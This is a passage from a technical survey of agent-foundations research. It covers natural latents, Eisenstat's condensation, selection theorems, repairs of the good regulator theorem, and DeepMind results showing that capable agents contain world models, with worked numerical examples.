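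The median is redundant but not a mediator, since knowing that heads came up more often leaves the two batches strongly dependent. The bias is a mediator, but for a coin its redundancy error in bits doesn't shrink as the batches grow. However large the batches are, the second halves the variance of the estimate, which is worth half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the bias of a die should be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500 because both give nearly the same estimate, but the two estimates can get closer in value without reducing the error in bits.

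Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post describes a related problem with exact averages. Suppose we replace the bias with the share of heads among all 1,000 flips. If the total is 612 heads and the first 999 flips contain 611, the last flip must have been heads. So the flips are not independent given the share, even though it is an excellent estimate of the bias. The last few digits of the share contain information about individual flips that a natural latent has to leave out. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this problem.

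### Translation between two agents

In the paper's motivating question, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, each using their own mediator, and Alice wants to be sure that hers is a function of Bob's. If hers is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem, Bob's mediator determines it.

Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$, or he could use $X_2$. For the guarantee to cover both choices, each observed variable must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other.

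The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also requires a natural latent, and often none exists. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each one flip of the same coin of unknown bias, there is no natural latent even to a good approximation, because one flip reveals far too little about the bias. A draft that Wentworth and Lorell circulated in March 2025 set up the problem for any number of observed variables, but the September version needs only two.

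The 2025 paper doesn't mention the Telephone Theorem or the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, and its proofs don't use them. It does keep two ideas from that period. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observed variables are independent given a deterministic constraint between them. They also give the example of a system that, over a long enough time, preserves one part of its state and scrambles the rest. The preserved part should be an approximate natural latent between the system's states at the start and the end, as the language was in the whispering game.

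The 2023 post kept only a conjecture from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois line of work, that natural latents lead to distributions of the same general family. The standard method of proof requires every combination of values to have positive probability, but natural latents depend on combinations that almost never occur, such as two chunks of the same gas at very different temperatures. The 2025 paper doesn't include the conjecture.

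### Latents with added noise

The 2023 post used a weaker second condition than the 2025 paper does. The observed variables had to give the same information about the latent, but they didn't have to determine it. Temperature combined with the result of an unrelated coin flip meets this condition, because each chunk of gas reveals the temperature and neither reveals anything about the coin. Such a latent is stochastic. In the 2025 paper, the latent must be deterministic, so temperature alone qualifies, but temperature combined with the coin flip doesn't.

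In the exact case, any stochastic natural latent over two variables can be converted into a deterministic one. The new latent is the list of probabilities that an observer would assign to the old latent's values after seeing $X_1$. By the weaker condition, these probabilities are the same after seeing $X_2$ or both variables, so each observed variable determines the list. The list keeps everything the observed variables reveal about the old latent, and it is still a mediator. In the gas example, it keeps the temperature and drops the coin.

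Approximation makes this harder, because two lists of probabilities can be close without being equal. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof for the approximate case in 2025. A companion result concerned resampling, which means replacing a latent with a fresh random draw based on the observed variables. Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this result was wrong, and Lorell published a replacement that measures the approximation differently. The September paper defines redundancy in the deterministic form from the start and doesn't use resampling, so the correction doesn't affect its theorems.

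### Notebooks at an information desk

In *Condensation*, Demski explains Eisenstat's theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks know none of the answers but can consult a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. After hearing all of a visitor's questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only thing to minimize is the total amount of text fetched.

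Suppose the list includes questions about fluid mechanics and about population dynamics, and both need differential equations. If each notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk has to carry the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Putting the chapter in a third notebook with both tags lets the clerk carry it only once. This helps only because visitors may ask several questions at once. If everyone asked just one question, the best system would be a separate compressed answer to each.

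The mathematical version replaces the answers with random variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and each notebook with a latent variable $Y_A$, where $A$ is the set of answers it contributes to. We must be able to rebuild each $X_i$ from the latents tagged with $i$. For a set of questions $B$, Eisenstat's conditioned score is

$$\text{score}(B) = \sum_{A \cap B \neq \emptyset} H\big(Y_A \mid Y_C \text{ for all } C \supsetneq A\big) \;\ge\; H(X_B)$$

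The sum covers every notebook the clerk fetches. Each notebook's entropy is conditioned on the more general notebooks, since the clerk will be carrying those anyway. A book on fluid mechanics, for example, can leave out material that is in the book on differential equations. The score is at least the entropy of the answers, because the clerk has to bring enough information to give them. If the score equals that entropy for every $B$, the condensation is perfect.

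Kirchner works through a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two options for that topic: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic carries 1 bit of information, and each word choice adds 1 more. The table compares three ways of filing this information.

| Question | Minimum (bits) | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
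|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the filing system that puts the topic under all three words is perfect. If the topic is filed under only words 2 and 3, word 1 needs its own copy, so looking up word 1 together with another word takes an extra bit.

Theorem 5.10 in Eisenstat's paper gives the two conditions under which a condensation is perfect. First, each answer a latent contributes to must be enough on its own to determine that latent, just as each word is enough to determine the topic. This is Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition, applied separately to each latent. Second, the latents must form a hierarchy in which the more general ones account for all the dependence between the more specific ones.

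Some data have no perfect condensation. An example is the results of two fair coin flips together with whether they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no varying quantity can be computed separately from each of the two, and the shared notebooks must all be empty. Each variable then needs its own bit, so the full set of questions takes 3 bits. The minimum is 2, because any two answers determine the third. Demski attributes failures of this sort to the fact that the information shared by three variables, in one standard measure, can be negative.

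Theorem 5.15 is the agreement theorem for the perfect case. If two people each find a perfect condensation of the same variables, then for every set $A$, the latent $Y_A$ together with all the more general latents above it carries the same information in both systems. The individual latents need not match. In the example, one person could file under word 1 just the bit that separates "cat" from "dog", and another could file the word itself. Both systems are perfect because the clerk already has the topic, and once we add the topic to each notebook, they contain the same information.

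Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect condensations. It bounds how much uncertainty one system leaves about a concept in the other. The bound grows with the amount of information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts and with the dependence that the hierarchy fails to explain. (Kirchner numbers the two agreement theorems 4.15 and 5.8.)

### What condensation took from earlier work

Eisenstat's paper notes that its motivation is very similar to that of natural latents. According to *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski 2026), both theories assume that two agents agree that a few given variables exist, such as the readings of scientific instruments, though the agents need not agree on their values. The goal in both is to show that the agents will then share many abstract concepts too.

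According to Demski's review, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests a single correct way to represent the world, and he would rather explain why particular agents share concepts. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because when its conditions hold, it picks out a correct set of latents just as Wentworth's does, up to differences that don't affect the information they contain.

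The only evidence that factored sets influenced condensation is that Eisenstat helped to develop factored space models. Demski's two posts, Kirchner's experiments and Gillen and Chiang's comparison all explain condensation without mentioning factored sets, and the first part of Eisenstat's survey of open problems doesn't mention them either. The condensation paper itself could still draw on them.

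### Gillen and Chiang's theorems

Gillen and Chiang wrote in March 2026 that nobody had yet worked through the similarities between condensation and natural latents mathematically. They proved results in both directions.

To get from condensation to natural latents, Gillen and Chiang start with a condensation whose scores are all within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For any group of observed variables, they bundle every latent that contributes to at least two members of the group. The members are approximately independent given the bundle, because it contains everything they share. If any one member is left out, the bundle can still be approximately recovered from the remaining members, since each latent in it contributes to at least one of them. Gillen and Chiang call this bundle a weak natural latent. An ordinary natural latent has to be recoverable from each member alone.

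A variant of Kirchner's example shows the difference. Words 1 and 2 are either both English or both French, and word 3 is always English. A perfect condensation files the topic under all three words and the language under the first two. The bundle for all three words contains both the topic and the language. Any two words determine the bundle, but word 3 alone doesn't determine the language, so the bundle is only a weak natural latent for all three words, though it is an ordinary one for words 1 and 2.

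Gillen and Chiang's condition for an ordinary natural latent is that the group has no lower-level structure, meaning that the latents contributing to every member contain approximately everything that any of the members share. In the modified example, words 1 and 2 meet this condition, as do words 1 and 3, which share only the topic, but the full set of three words does not. One condensation therefore yields many natural latents, for different groups of variables.

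To go the other way, they take an approximate natural latent $\Lambda$ with error $\varepsilon$ in each of its two conditions. They file $\Lambda$ under all the observed variables, file each $X_i$ under itself and leave every other notebook empty. For any set of questions $B$, the conditioned score is then at most

$$H(\Lambda) + \sum_{i \in B} H(X_i \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; H(\Lambda) + H(X_B \mid \Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; H(X_B) + H(\Lambda \mid X_B) + \varepsilon \;\le\; H(X_B) + 2\varepsilon$$

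The first inequality uses mediation and the last uses redundancy, so each condition adds one $\varepsilon$ and the error doubles.

The same construction shows that Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15. Two exact natural latents over the same variables give two perfect condensations, each with its natural latent at the top. Nothing lies above the top latent, so by the theorem each natural latent is a function of the other. Eisenstat's theorem also covers concepts made up of several layers of latents, but it guarantees agreement only about a latent combined with those above it.

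These theorems show that the two theories overlap, but they aren't evidence that Eisenstat derived his from Wentworth's. The definitions and proofs mentioned here for each theory don't depend on the other theory. Only Gillen and Chiang's own results depend on both. People working separately on how to describe information that several variables share could easily arrive at related conditions, because they would use the same tools, entropy and conditional independence. Still, natural latents came first and Eisenstat knew of them, so he may have drawn ideas from them in ways that don't appear in the mathematics.

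### Looser conditions

Perfect condensation is very demanding because a single observation must reveal every latent that contributes to it. One coin flip, for example, doesn't reveal the coin's bias. Eisenstat's 2026 survey of research directions addresses this with the "almost perfect" property, which requires only that we can approximately recover a latent from any sufficiently large set of the observations it contributes to. Like Gillen and Chiang's weak natural latents, this property allows the evidence for a concept to be spread over several observations.

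Eisenstat's main example uses a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The biases can be inferred from enough of these sums but not from any single one, so they should form an almost perfect condensation. Eisenstat calls the example somewhat artificial and wants better ones.

In many realistic cases the latents may not match one to one. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and others its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, it is unclear which facts belong to which latent. Eisenstat also considers a random walk, which moves one step up or down at each moment. Two people could summarise it by recording its position at different times. The position at time 52 has an entropy of about 3.9 bits, which falls to half a bit once the positions at times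 51 and 53 are known. So a few latents in one summary can nearly determine a latent in the other, even though no single latent corresponds to it. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best kind of agreement to expect here.

He also noted that almost perfect condensation had no clear relation to the score. A researcher whom Chiang mentored at the Iliad fellowship has since found one. The gap between a condensation's score and the minimum equals the dependence between latents that the hierarchy doesn't explain plus the uncertainty about the latents that remains once we know the answers. Neither term can be negative, so a low score implies that we can recover the latents and that the hierarchy holds. The converse needs a stronger assumption about recovery.

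Condensation also has a version for particular strings of data instead of probabilities, which replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Demski found that recording one coin flip in this version takes a whole bit even if heads has a probability of 99.999%, so a notebook describing the bias saves nothing unless each answer covers several flips. He suggests fixing this by letting symbols count for different amounts toward the length, with symbols for likelier results counting less, but hasn't worked out the details.

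Kirchner tried the score on language models. The experiments compared sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with known shared concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. On 50,000 openings of children's stories, it again did better than principal components, which did better than random directions.

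The order changed on a task in which GPT-2 had to recognise that a word from earlier in the prompt had appeared again. The shared concept was the identity of the repeated word, one of 50, which carries 5.6 bits of information. Each method had four yes-or-no features to capture it. Each of the autoencoder's features picked out a single word that appeared 2% of the time, so the four captured less than 0.6 bits in total. Each of the principal components was active for about 20% of the words, so the four could capture up to 2.9 bits. The score behaved sensibly in these tests, but Kirchner hasn't tested the agreement theorem. Testing it would mean training two autoencoders separately and checking whether they find the same concepts when both score well. Chan and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of experiment was missing.

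### A natural latent in a factored set

The following example comes from none of the works above. Take a factored set with three factors $L$, $N_1$ and $N_2$, and let

$$X_1 = (L, N_1), \qquad X_2 = (L, N_2)$$

In Kirchner's example, $L$ would be the topic, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the choices of the first two words. The history of $X_1$ is $\{L, N_1\}$ and that of $X_2$ is $\{L, N_2\}$, so the two variables are not orthogonal. Given $L$, their histories shrink to $\{N_1\}$ and $\{N_2\}$, which share no factors. By the fundamental theorem, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are therefore independent given $L$ in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Each variable also contains $L$, so $L$ is an exact natural latent whatever the probabilities of the factors. $L$ also comes before both variables in Garrabrant's time order, as we would expect of something that helps to produce them.

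A natural latent need not be a factor, and it can contain less information than the factors that two variables' histories share. Suppose two fair coins are hidden, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ each record whether the coins match, along with some separate noise. The natural latent is whether the coins match, which is 1 bit. The shared factors are the two coins themselves, which contain 2 bits, and neither observed variable reveals how each coin landed. This is a counterexample to the forum comment that identified the shared roots of two variables with a minimal natural latent. The shared roots are always a mediator, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem they determine the natural latent if there is one, but they may contain more information.

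The theories also differ in how they treat variables that are almost independent. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 51% of the time. In a factored set, the fair coin's result and whether the two coins match are not orthogonal, because they share a factor, yet they have only about 0.0003 bits of information in common. In Wentworth and Lorell's framework, they are very nearly independent, so a constant can serve as their natural latent. Any general theorem connecting the two programs would have to either give factored sets a measure of error or consider only exact natural latents.

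The comment about shared roots is the closest published statement of this link. Two web searches that paired factored sets with natural latents found no theorem relating them, but they could easily have missed a result in a forum thread.

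## Selection theorems and later proofs about world models

Natural latents relate one agent's concepts to another's, but only if both agents already model the world. Wentworth hoped that selection theorems would explain why agents have such models by deriving an agent's structure from the process that produced it. Several researchers have since proved theorems that fit this description, though the best known of these drew little on Wentworth's program.

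### The form of a selection theorem

A selection theorem assumes part of an agent's type signature and derives the rest. Coherence theorems, for instance, assume that the agent deals with the world only through bets on a fixed list of outcomes, and derive a probability distribution and a utility function. According to *Selection Theorems*, a theorem can show that any strategy without a certain structure does worse than some other strategy, without mentioning selection. One then expects evolution, training or a market to find the better strategy.

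A selection theorem covers every mechanism that performs well enough, whatever it is made of. DragonGod's review of *Selection Theorems* compares this to the limit on how fast any method can sort a list by comparing pairs of items. For example, three cards can be in six orders, but two comparisons have only four possible results, so no such method can always sort them in two comparisons.

In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth fits older results into this form. The Kelly criterion, a betting rule, best suits the name "selection theorem". Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake any share of their wealth, at even odds, on a coin that lands their way 60% of the time. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, which reaches 6.2 times the starting sum after ten bets, but by then the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke. Staking 20% each time maximises the expected logarithm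 of wealth, and almost certainly gives the fastest growth in the long run. Gamblers who act as if they care about the logarithm of their wealth will therefore end up with most of the money, whether or not people ought to care about it.

The coherence theorems are more contentious. Wentworth summarises them as saying that a strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is typically dominated, meaning that some other strategy is strictly better. *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that none of the theorems usually cited shows this. Wentworth's own work on markets partly supports this objection. Two people who accept a trade only if both agree will never end up with something both like less, yet no single utility function describes their choices. Wentworth concluded that committees of this kind are the right type signature for agents with internal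 state, although he had proved only the version without probabilities.

In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Charlie Steiner asked what stops a researcher from modelling people in whichever way suits the task. Wentworth replied that a system may not fit the form the researcher wants. For example, if tomorrow's temperature will be either 5 or 25 degrees, a single best guess of 15 is convenient but misleading.

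Wentworth also encouraged people to strengthen existing theorems. One of his examples extends the 2016 paper on logical induction by Garrabrant, Critch and others, which predates all five programs. That paper showed how to build a certain kind of ideal reasoner as a market, and Wentworth says he showed that every such reasoner behaves like a market.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Wentworth's main example of fixing a gap in an older theorem concerns a famous claim from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event $S$ and the response $R$ determine an outcome $Z$. When a hunter shoots at pheasants, for example, $S$ includes the bird's path, $R$ is what the hunter does, and $Z$ is a hit or a miss. Conant and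 Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy $H(Z)$, so that the outcome varies as little as possible.

Their theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the event, $h: S \to R$. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses for one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one and drop the rest.

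Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model of the system, and conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. But this definition is very weak. A photographer who wants a room dark in all weather can keep the shutters closed. The response never changes, but a constant is still a function of the weather, so the closed shutters count as a model of it. Conant and Ashby also admit that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, though they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

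Wentworth called this possibly "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objected to the weak notion of a model and to the proof's assumption that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer anything. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post from August 2022, also describes the theorem as correct but trivial.

### A memory that has to hold probabilities

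Wentworth published his repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), more than seven months before he proposed the wider program. He changed the problem in three steps.

First, he gave the regulator an input $X$ that determines the state $S$, instead of giving it $S$ directly. The old proof still works, and its conclusion is now less trivial, because the regulator's response depends only on $S$ even though it receives only $X$.

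Next, he let $X$ be incomplete evidence and replaced low entropy with high expected utility. Two inputs that give the same posterior, meaning the same probabilities $P[S \mid X]`$ for the state, then present the regulator with the same decision. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds only to the posterior. It behaves *as if* it first calculated the posterior, but it might use a lookup table instead.

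In the last step, the regulator sees $X$, stores a note $M$, and later sees a second input $Y$ that determines which decision it faces. It must then respond using only $M$ and $Y$. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and that the note contains as little information as possible. He also assumes that the later decisions are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, some value of $Y$ calls for different responses.

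Suppose a bettor studies the evening sky, which can look four ways, with a 20%, 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rain the next day. In the morning somebody offers a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, for either 30 or 60 cents. With a 20% chance of rain, the bettor should refuse both prices. With 50% they should pay 30 cents but not 60, and with 80% they should accept either. The overnight note therefore has to distinguish three cases, and the shortest adequate note merges the two skies that both mean 20%. The note and the posterior carry the same information:

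$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P[S \mid X = x] = P[S \mid X = x']$$

If the price were always 30 cents, the note would only need to contain "buy" or "don't buy", and nobody could recover the probability of rain from it.

This theorem improves on the 1970 one because it describes something inside the regulator and not only its behaviour. However, it assumes that the regulator has a separate memory with limited space, and derives only what that memory contains. Wentworth later called this bottleneck somewhat artificial and wanted a theorem that explicitly included the selection process.

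### Natural abstractions as a hoped-for conclusion

Wentworth set out the theorems he hoped for in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). He expected some to show that agents evolve to reason with natural abstractions under a fairly broad range of conditions, and others to show that the agents' goals are also about natural abstractions. The post does not prove either result.

The post also borrows from Garrabrant, who had suggested the type signature $(A \to B) \to A$ for an agent. $A$ stands for actions and $B$ for outcomes, so $A \to B$ is a model of what each action leads to. The agent takes this model as input and returns an action. Wentworth guessed that some chunks of the physical world have this form if we keep only the information about them that reaches distant places. This conjecture cannot be stated without both Garrabrant's type signature and natural abstractions,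 and no theorem yet depends on it.

Much of the post concerns whether selected systems will be modular, with separate parts for goals, world models and planning. Wentworth saw this as Garrabrant's question about agent structure, and thought the answer was yes for large evolved agents in complex environments. He cited simulations in which modular systems evolved when the goals they faced varied in a modular way. The natural abstraction hypothesis would explain why real environments vary this way. Steiner suggested a different reason for bodies to be modular, which is that a small mutation can then make a large but useful change, such as adding a body segment.

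Wentworth's other argument was that selection finds broad peaks, where small changes in a system's parameters cost little performance, and that modular systems have broader peaks. For two parameters, he measured breadth with the determinant

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} a & c \\ c & b \end{pmatrix} = ab - c^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe how sharply performance curves as each parameter changes alone, and $c$ describes how much the two interact. The determinant is largest when $c = 0$, and Wentworth concluded that peaks are broadest when parameters don't interact. But a larger determinant means a *narrower* peak. If $a = b = 1$, an interaction of 0.8 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.36, and the area of parameter settings that lose less than a given small amount grows by two thirds. By this measure interaction makes peaks broader, so the calculation counts against the conclusion Wentworth drew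 from it. He had described these arguments as hand-wavy.

The repaired good regulator theorem comes closest to linking the two programs with a proof. Wentworth notes that its key step is an instance of what he calls the Minimal Map Theorem, by which the smallest summary of $X$ that keeps everything relevant to $S$ is the posterior. Work on natural abstractions also studies small summaries that keep whatever matters elsewhere. But the post proves the step directly, without the Telephone Theorem or natural latents, and the proofs in *Natural Latents* use no selection theorem. A March 2024 post on the concepts behind natural latents links to the repair, so the two programs are in contact, but the link doesn't show that either depends on the other.

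### Agents that cope with change

The next two theorems came from Google DeepMind. *Factored Space Models* cites the first in its opening argument. That theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), concerns an agent that makes a single decision after observing part of its environment. Somebody changes the environment and tells the agent how. The change may fix a variable, alter its value by a set rule, or be picked at random from such alterations. The agent is robust if it does nearly as well as possible after every such change.

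Suppose a walker looks at a barometer before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Low readings go with rain, but the walker can't tell from that alone whether the weather moves the needle or the needle causes the weather. If a friend jams the needle at "low" and says so, the walker should ignore the reading in the first case and expect rain in the second. A walker who decides well after every such change must have the direction of cause and effect right.

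The proof also recovers probabilities from the points where the best decision switches. Suppose it rains on 80% of days, and the walker scores a point for correctly guessing rain or no rain. A machine prevents rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain is then $0.8(1-q)$, which drops below one half once $q$ exceeds 0.375. An observer who sees the walker's guess change at that point can calculate that it normally rains on 80% of days.

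Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, an optimal agent's decisions reveal the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

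The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to handle changes to every variable in the environment, including variables it can't see. Its decision must also have no effect on the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. This second assumption holds for a doctor's diagnosis or a forecast, but not for a robot moving around a room. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove it.

Their only reference to Wentworth is to the repair post, which they cite in a paragraph on Conant and Ashby for the point that the regulator's "model" could be trivial. They then offer their own theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem, but it does not build on the post. An illustrated summary of the paper, later posted on the forum, makes a closer connection by linking to Wentworth's list of hoped-for theorems. The forum's tags are weak evidence that one work builds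 on another, since a single user had attached the *Selection Theorems* tag to at least seven of the posts on its page.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The following year, Richens and Everitt worked with two colleagues on *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which covers agents whose actions do change their environment. They assume that the environment is finite, that its rules don't change, that the agent sees all of it, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's goals are made of many steps in order, and a goal can offer alternatives. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Their only assumption about how the agent works is that it doesn't choose at random.

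The proof estimates a probability from the agent's choices. For example, a robot might have a lever that opens a door on 30% of pulls. The robot can raise its left arm and then pull the lever 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most $k$ times. Or it can raise its right arm before the 100 pulls and succeed if the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence the door, so it should pick the more likely result, and the arm it raises shows which result that is. The chance of at most 29 openings is 46%, and the chance of at most 30 is 55%, so a perfect robot switches from its right arm to its left at $k = 30$. The proof's algorithm then estimates the lever's probability as $(30 - \tfrac{1}{2})/100 = 0.295$.

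An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat P$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of steps in a goal. A task with 100 pulls has 201 steps, so for the lever and a failure rate of 10% the error is at most about 0.05. Longer goals give better estimates, even if the agent fails often.

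The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A robot trying to open a door on its next pull has to know which of two levers works more often, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any particular transition probability.

They tested a simplified algorithm in random environments with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that one can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, without testing whether an agent trained without an explicit model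 would contain one. Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 hardly helped, probably because the remaining errors were mostly in the agents' own models.

In this theorem, the model that an agent "contains" is in its policy, the complete list of what it would do for every goal and history. An enormous lookup table would therefore satisfy the theorem, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they don't show the agent uses the model to plan. Wentworth's theorem gives more information about the agent's internals because it identifies the contents of a particular memory, but it has to assume that the memory exists.

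The two DeepMind theorems also recover different knowledge from agents. If two features of the environment change at the same moment, transition probabilities alone generally can't show which caused the other. An agent could therefore pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which was the cause, but the robust agent of the 2024 theorem has to know this. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

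Conant and Ashby's regulator may do the same thing in every state, and the 2025 paper cites Wentworth for further discussion of this, as the 2024 paper did. Its proof uses standard results about decision processes and the binomial distribution, so the 2025 theorem, like the 2024 one, didn't need Wentworth's program.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) return to Conant and Ashby's theorem from the perspective of artificial life, a field that has produced many simple systems that do their jobs with no apparent model. They take these systems as a sign that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its narrow setting. Their own theorem requires only that the agent succeeds at a regulation task. Whenever it does, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it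 senses more.

The model is thus part of the observer's description, and the theorem doesn't require a matching component inside the agent. An observer could presumably attribute a belief even to the closed shutters, though that belief would never change. This makes the theorem much broader than Wentworth's but also weaker, since it gives no reason to expect anything like a model inside the agent.

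Virgo presented this work at the April 2024 boundaries workshop, so people interested in Critch's program heard about it well before publication. Virgo and colleagues credit Wentworth and the mathematician John Baez with noticing earlier, in blog posts, that the 1970 theorem proves less than its title claims. The new theorem takes a different approach from Wentworth's repair and puts no penalty on using memory.

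### Work that starts from the repair

Other work does begin with Wentworth's version. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (November 2024) explains the original theorem for readers interested in selection theorems. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025) extends the first two steps of Wentworth's result. It keeps his setting but weakens an assumption, so the outcome can be partly random even when the state and the response are fixed.

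Wentworth had been unsure whether his second step holds if the aim is still to minimise entropy, but it does, even with random outcomes. If two inputs give the same posterior, each response leads to the same mixture of outcomes after either input, so only the overall proportions in which the regulator uses its responses matter. Mixing responses never gives lower entropy than using the best single response. Suppose one response leads to outcome 1 in 90% of cases and outcome 2 in the rest, and another does the reverse. If the problem contains nothing else, either response alone gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, and an equal mixture gives 1 bit. Some optimal regulator therefore picks a single response for each posterior.

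Two more recent posts that link to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* cover related results from control theory, the internal model principle (May 2025) and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem (December 2025). Under the latter, a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system by at most as much as the best controller that sees nothing, plus one bit for each bit of information it uses about the system's state. Suppose a light switch is up or down with equal probability, and a controller can flip it or leave it. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the 1 bit of uncertainty about where the switch ends up. To remove that bit, it has to use 1 bit of information about the switch. Closed shutters darken a room without using any information about the weather, so they don't count as having a model under this theorem, though they do under Conant and Ashby's.

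The most substantial recent proof comes from Dovetail Research, but it builds on the DeepMind work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of Richens and colleagues' assumptions: that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that it never acts at random. The introduction starts from their theorem and doesn't mention selection theorems. The proof for agents that can act at random reuses the goals from their paper and their lemmas about the best possible chance of achieving each one.

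If the robot with the lever tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise, it would succeed half the time for every $k$. That is always at least half of the best possible chance of success, but an observer would learn nothing about the door from the robot's behaviour. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. An agent with a failure rate of 10% must raise its left arm more often than its right whenever the chance of at most $k$ openings exceeds about 56%, so an observer can still find roughly where it switches. For 100 pulls, the bound on the error rises from about 0.05 to 0.07.

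Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the 2025 theorem formally assumes. It only needs to handle goals that offer two alternatives, each a fixed sequence of steps. Richens and colleagues' simplified algorithm already used goals like these. If a lever works 60% of the time, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.6%, which lies between the chances of five failures in a row (1.0%) and six (0.4%). If an agent chooses five failures over ten successes, but ten successes over six failures, its choices imply an estimate of about 0.602 for the lever's probability of working. Cifuentes proves that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound.

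However, these goals are almost impossible to achieve. The probability of a hundred successes in a row with the same lever is less than one in $10^{22}$. An agent counts as competent only if it does nearly as well as possible even at such goals, and ordinary training would give it almost no incentive to do so.

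## Infra-Bayesianism: a long internal chain with few outside links

The theorems about world models concern what an agent must know if it already does well. Kosoy and Appel ask how an agent can do well if all its hypotheses about the world are wrong. Their program has produced results steadily since 2020, and most of its later work builds on earlier work by Kosoy or Appel. But the results form two lines, one on the forum and one in learning theory papers, with fewer formal connections between them than one would expect from their shared name.

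### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian agent can make mistakes even about a part of the world for which it has a correct hypothesis. Kosoy explained this on AXRP with a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits vary in a way the agent hasn't considered.

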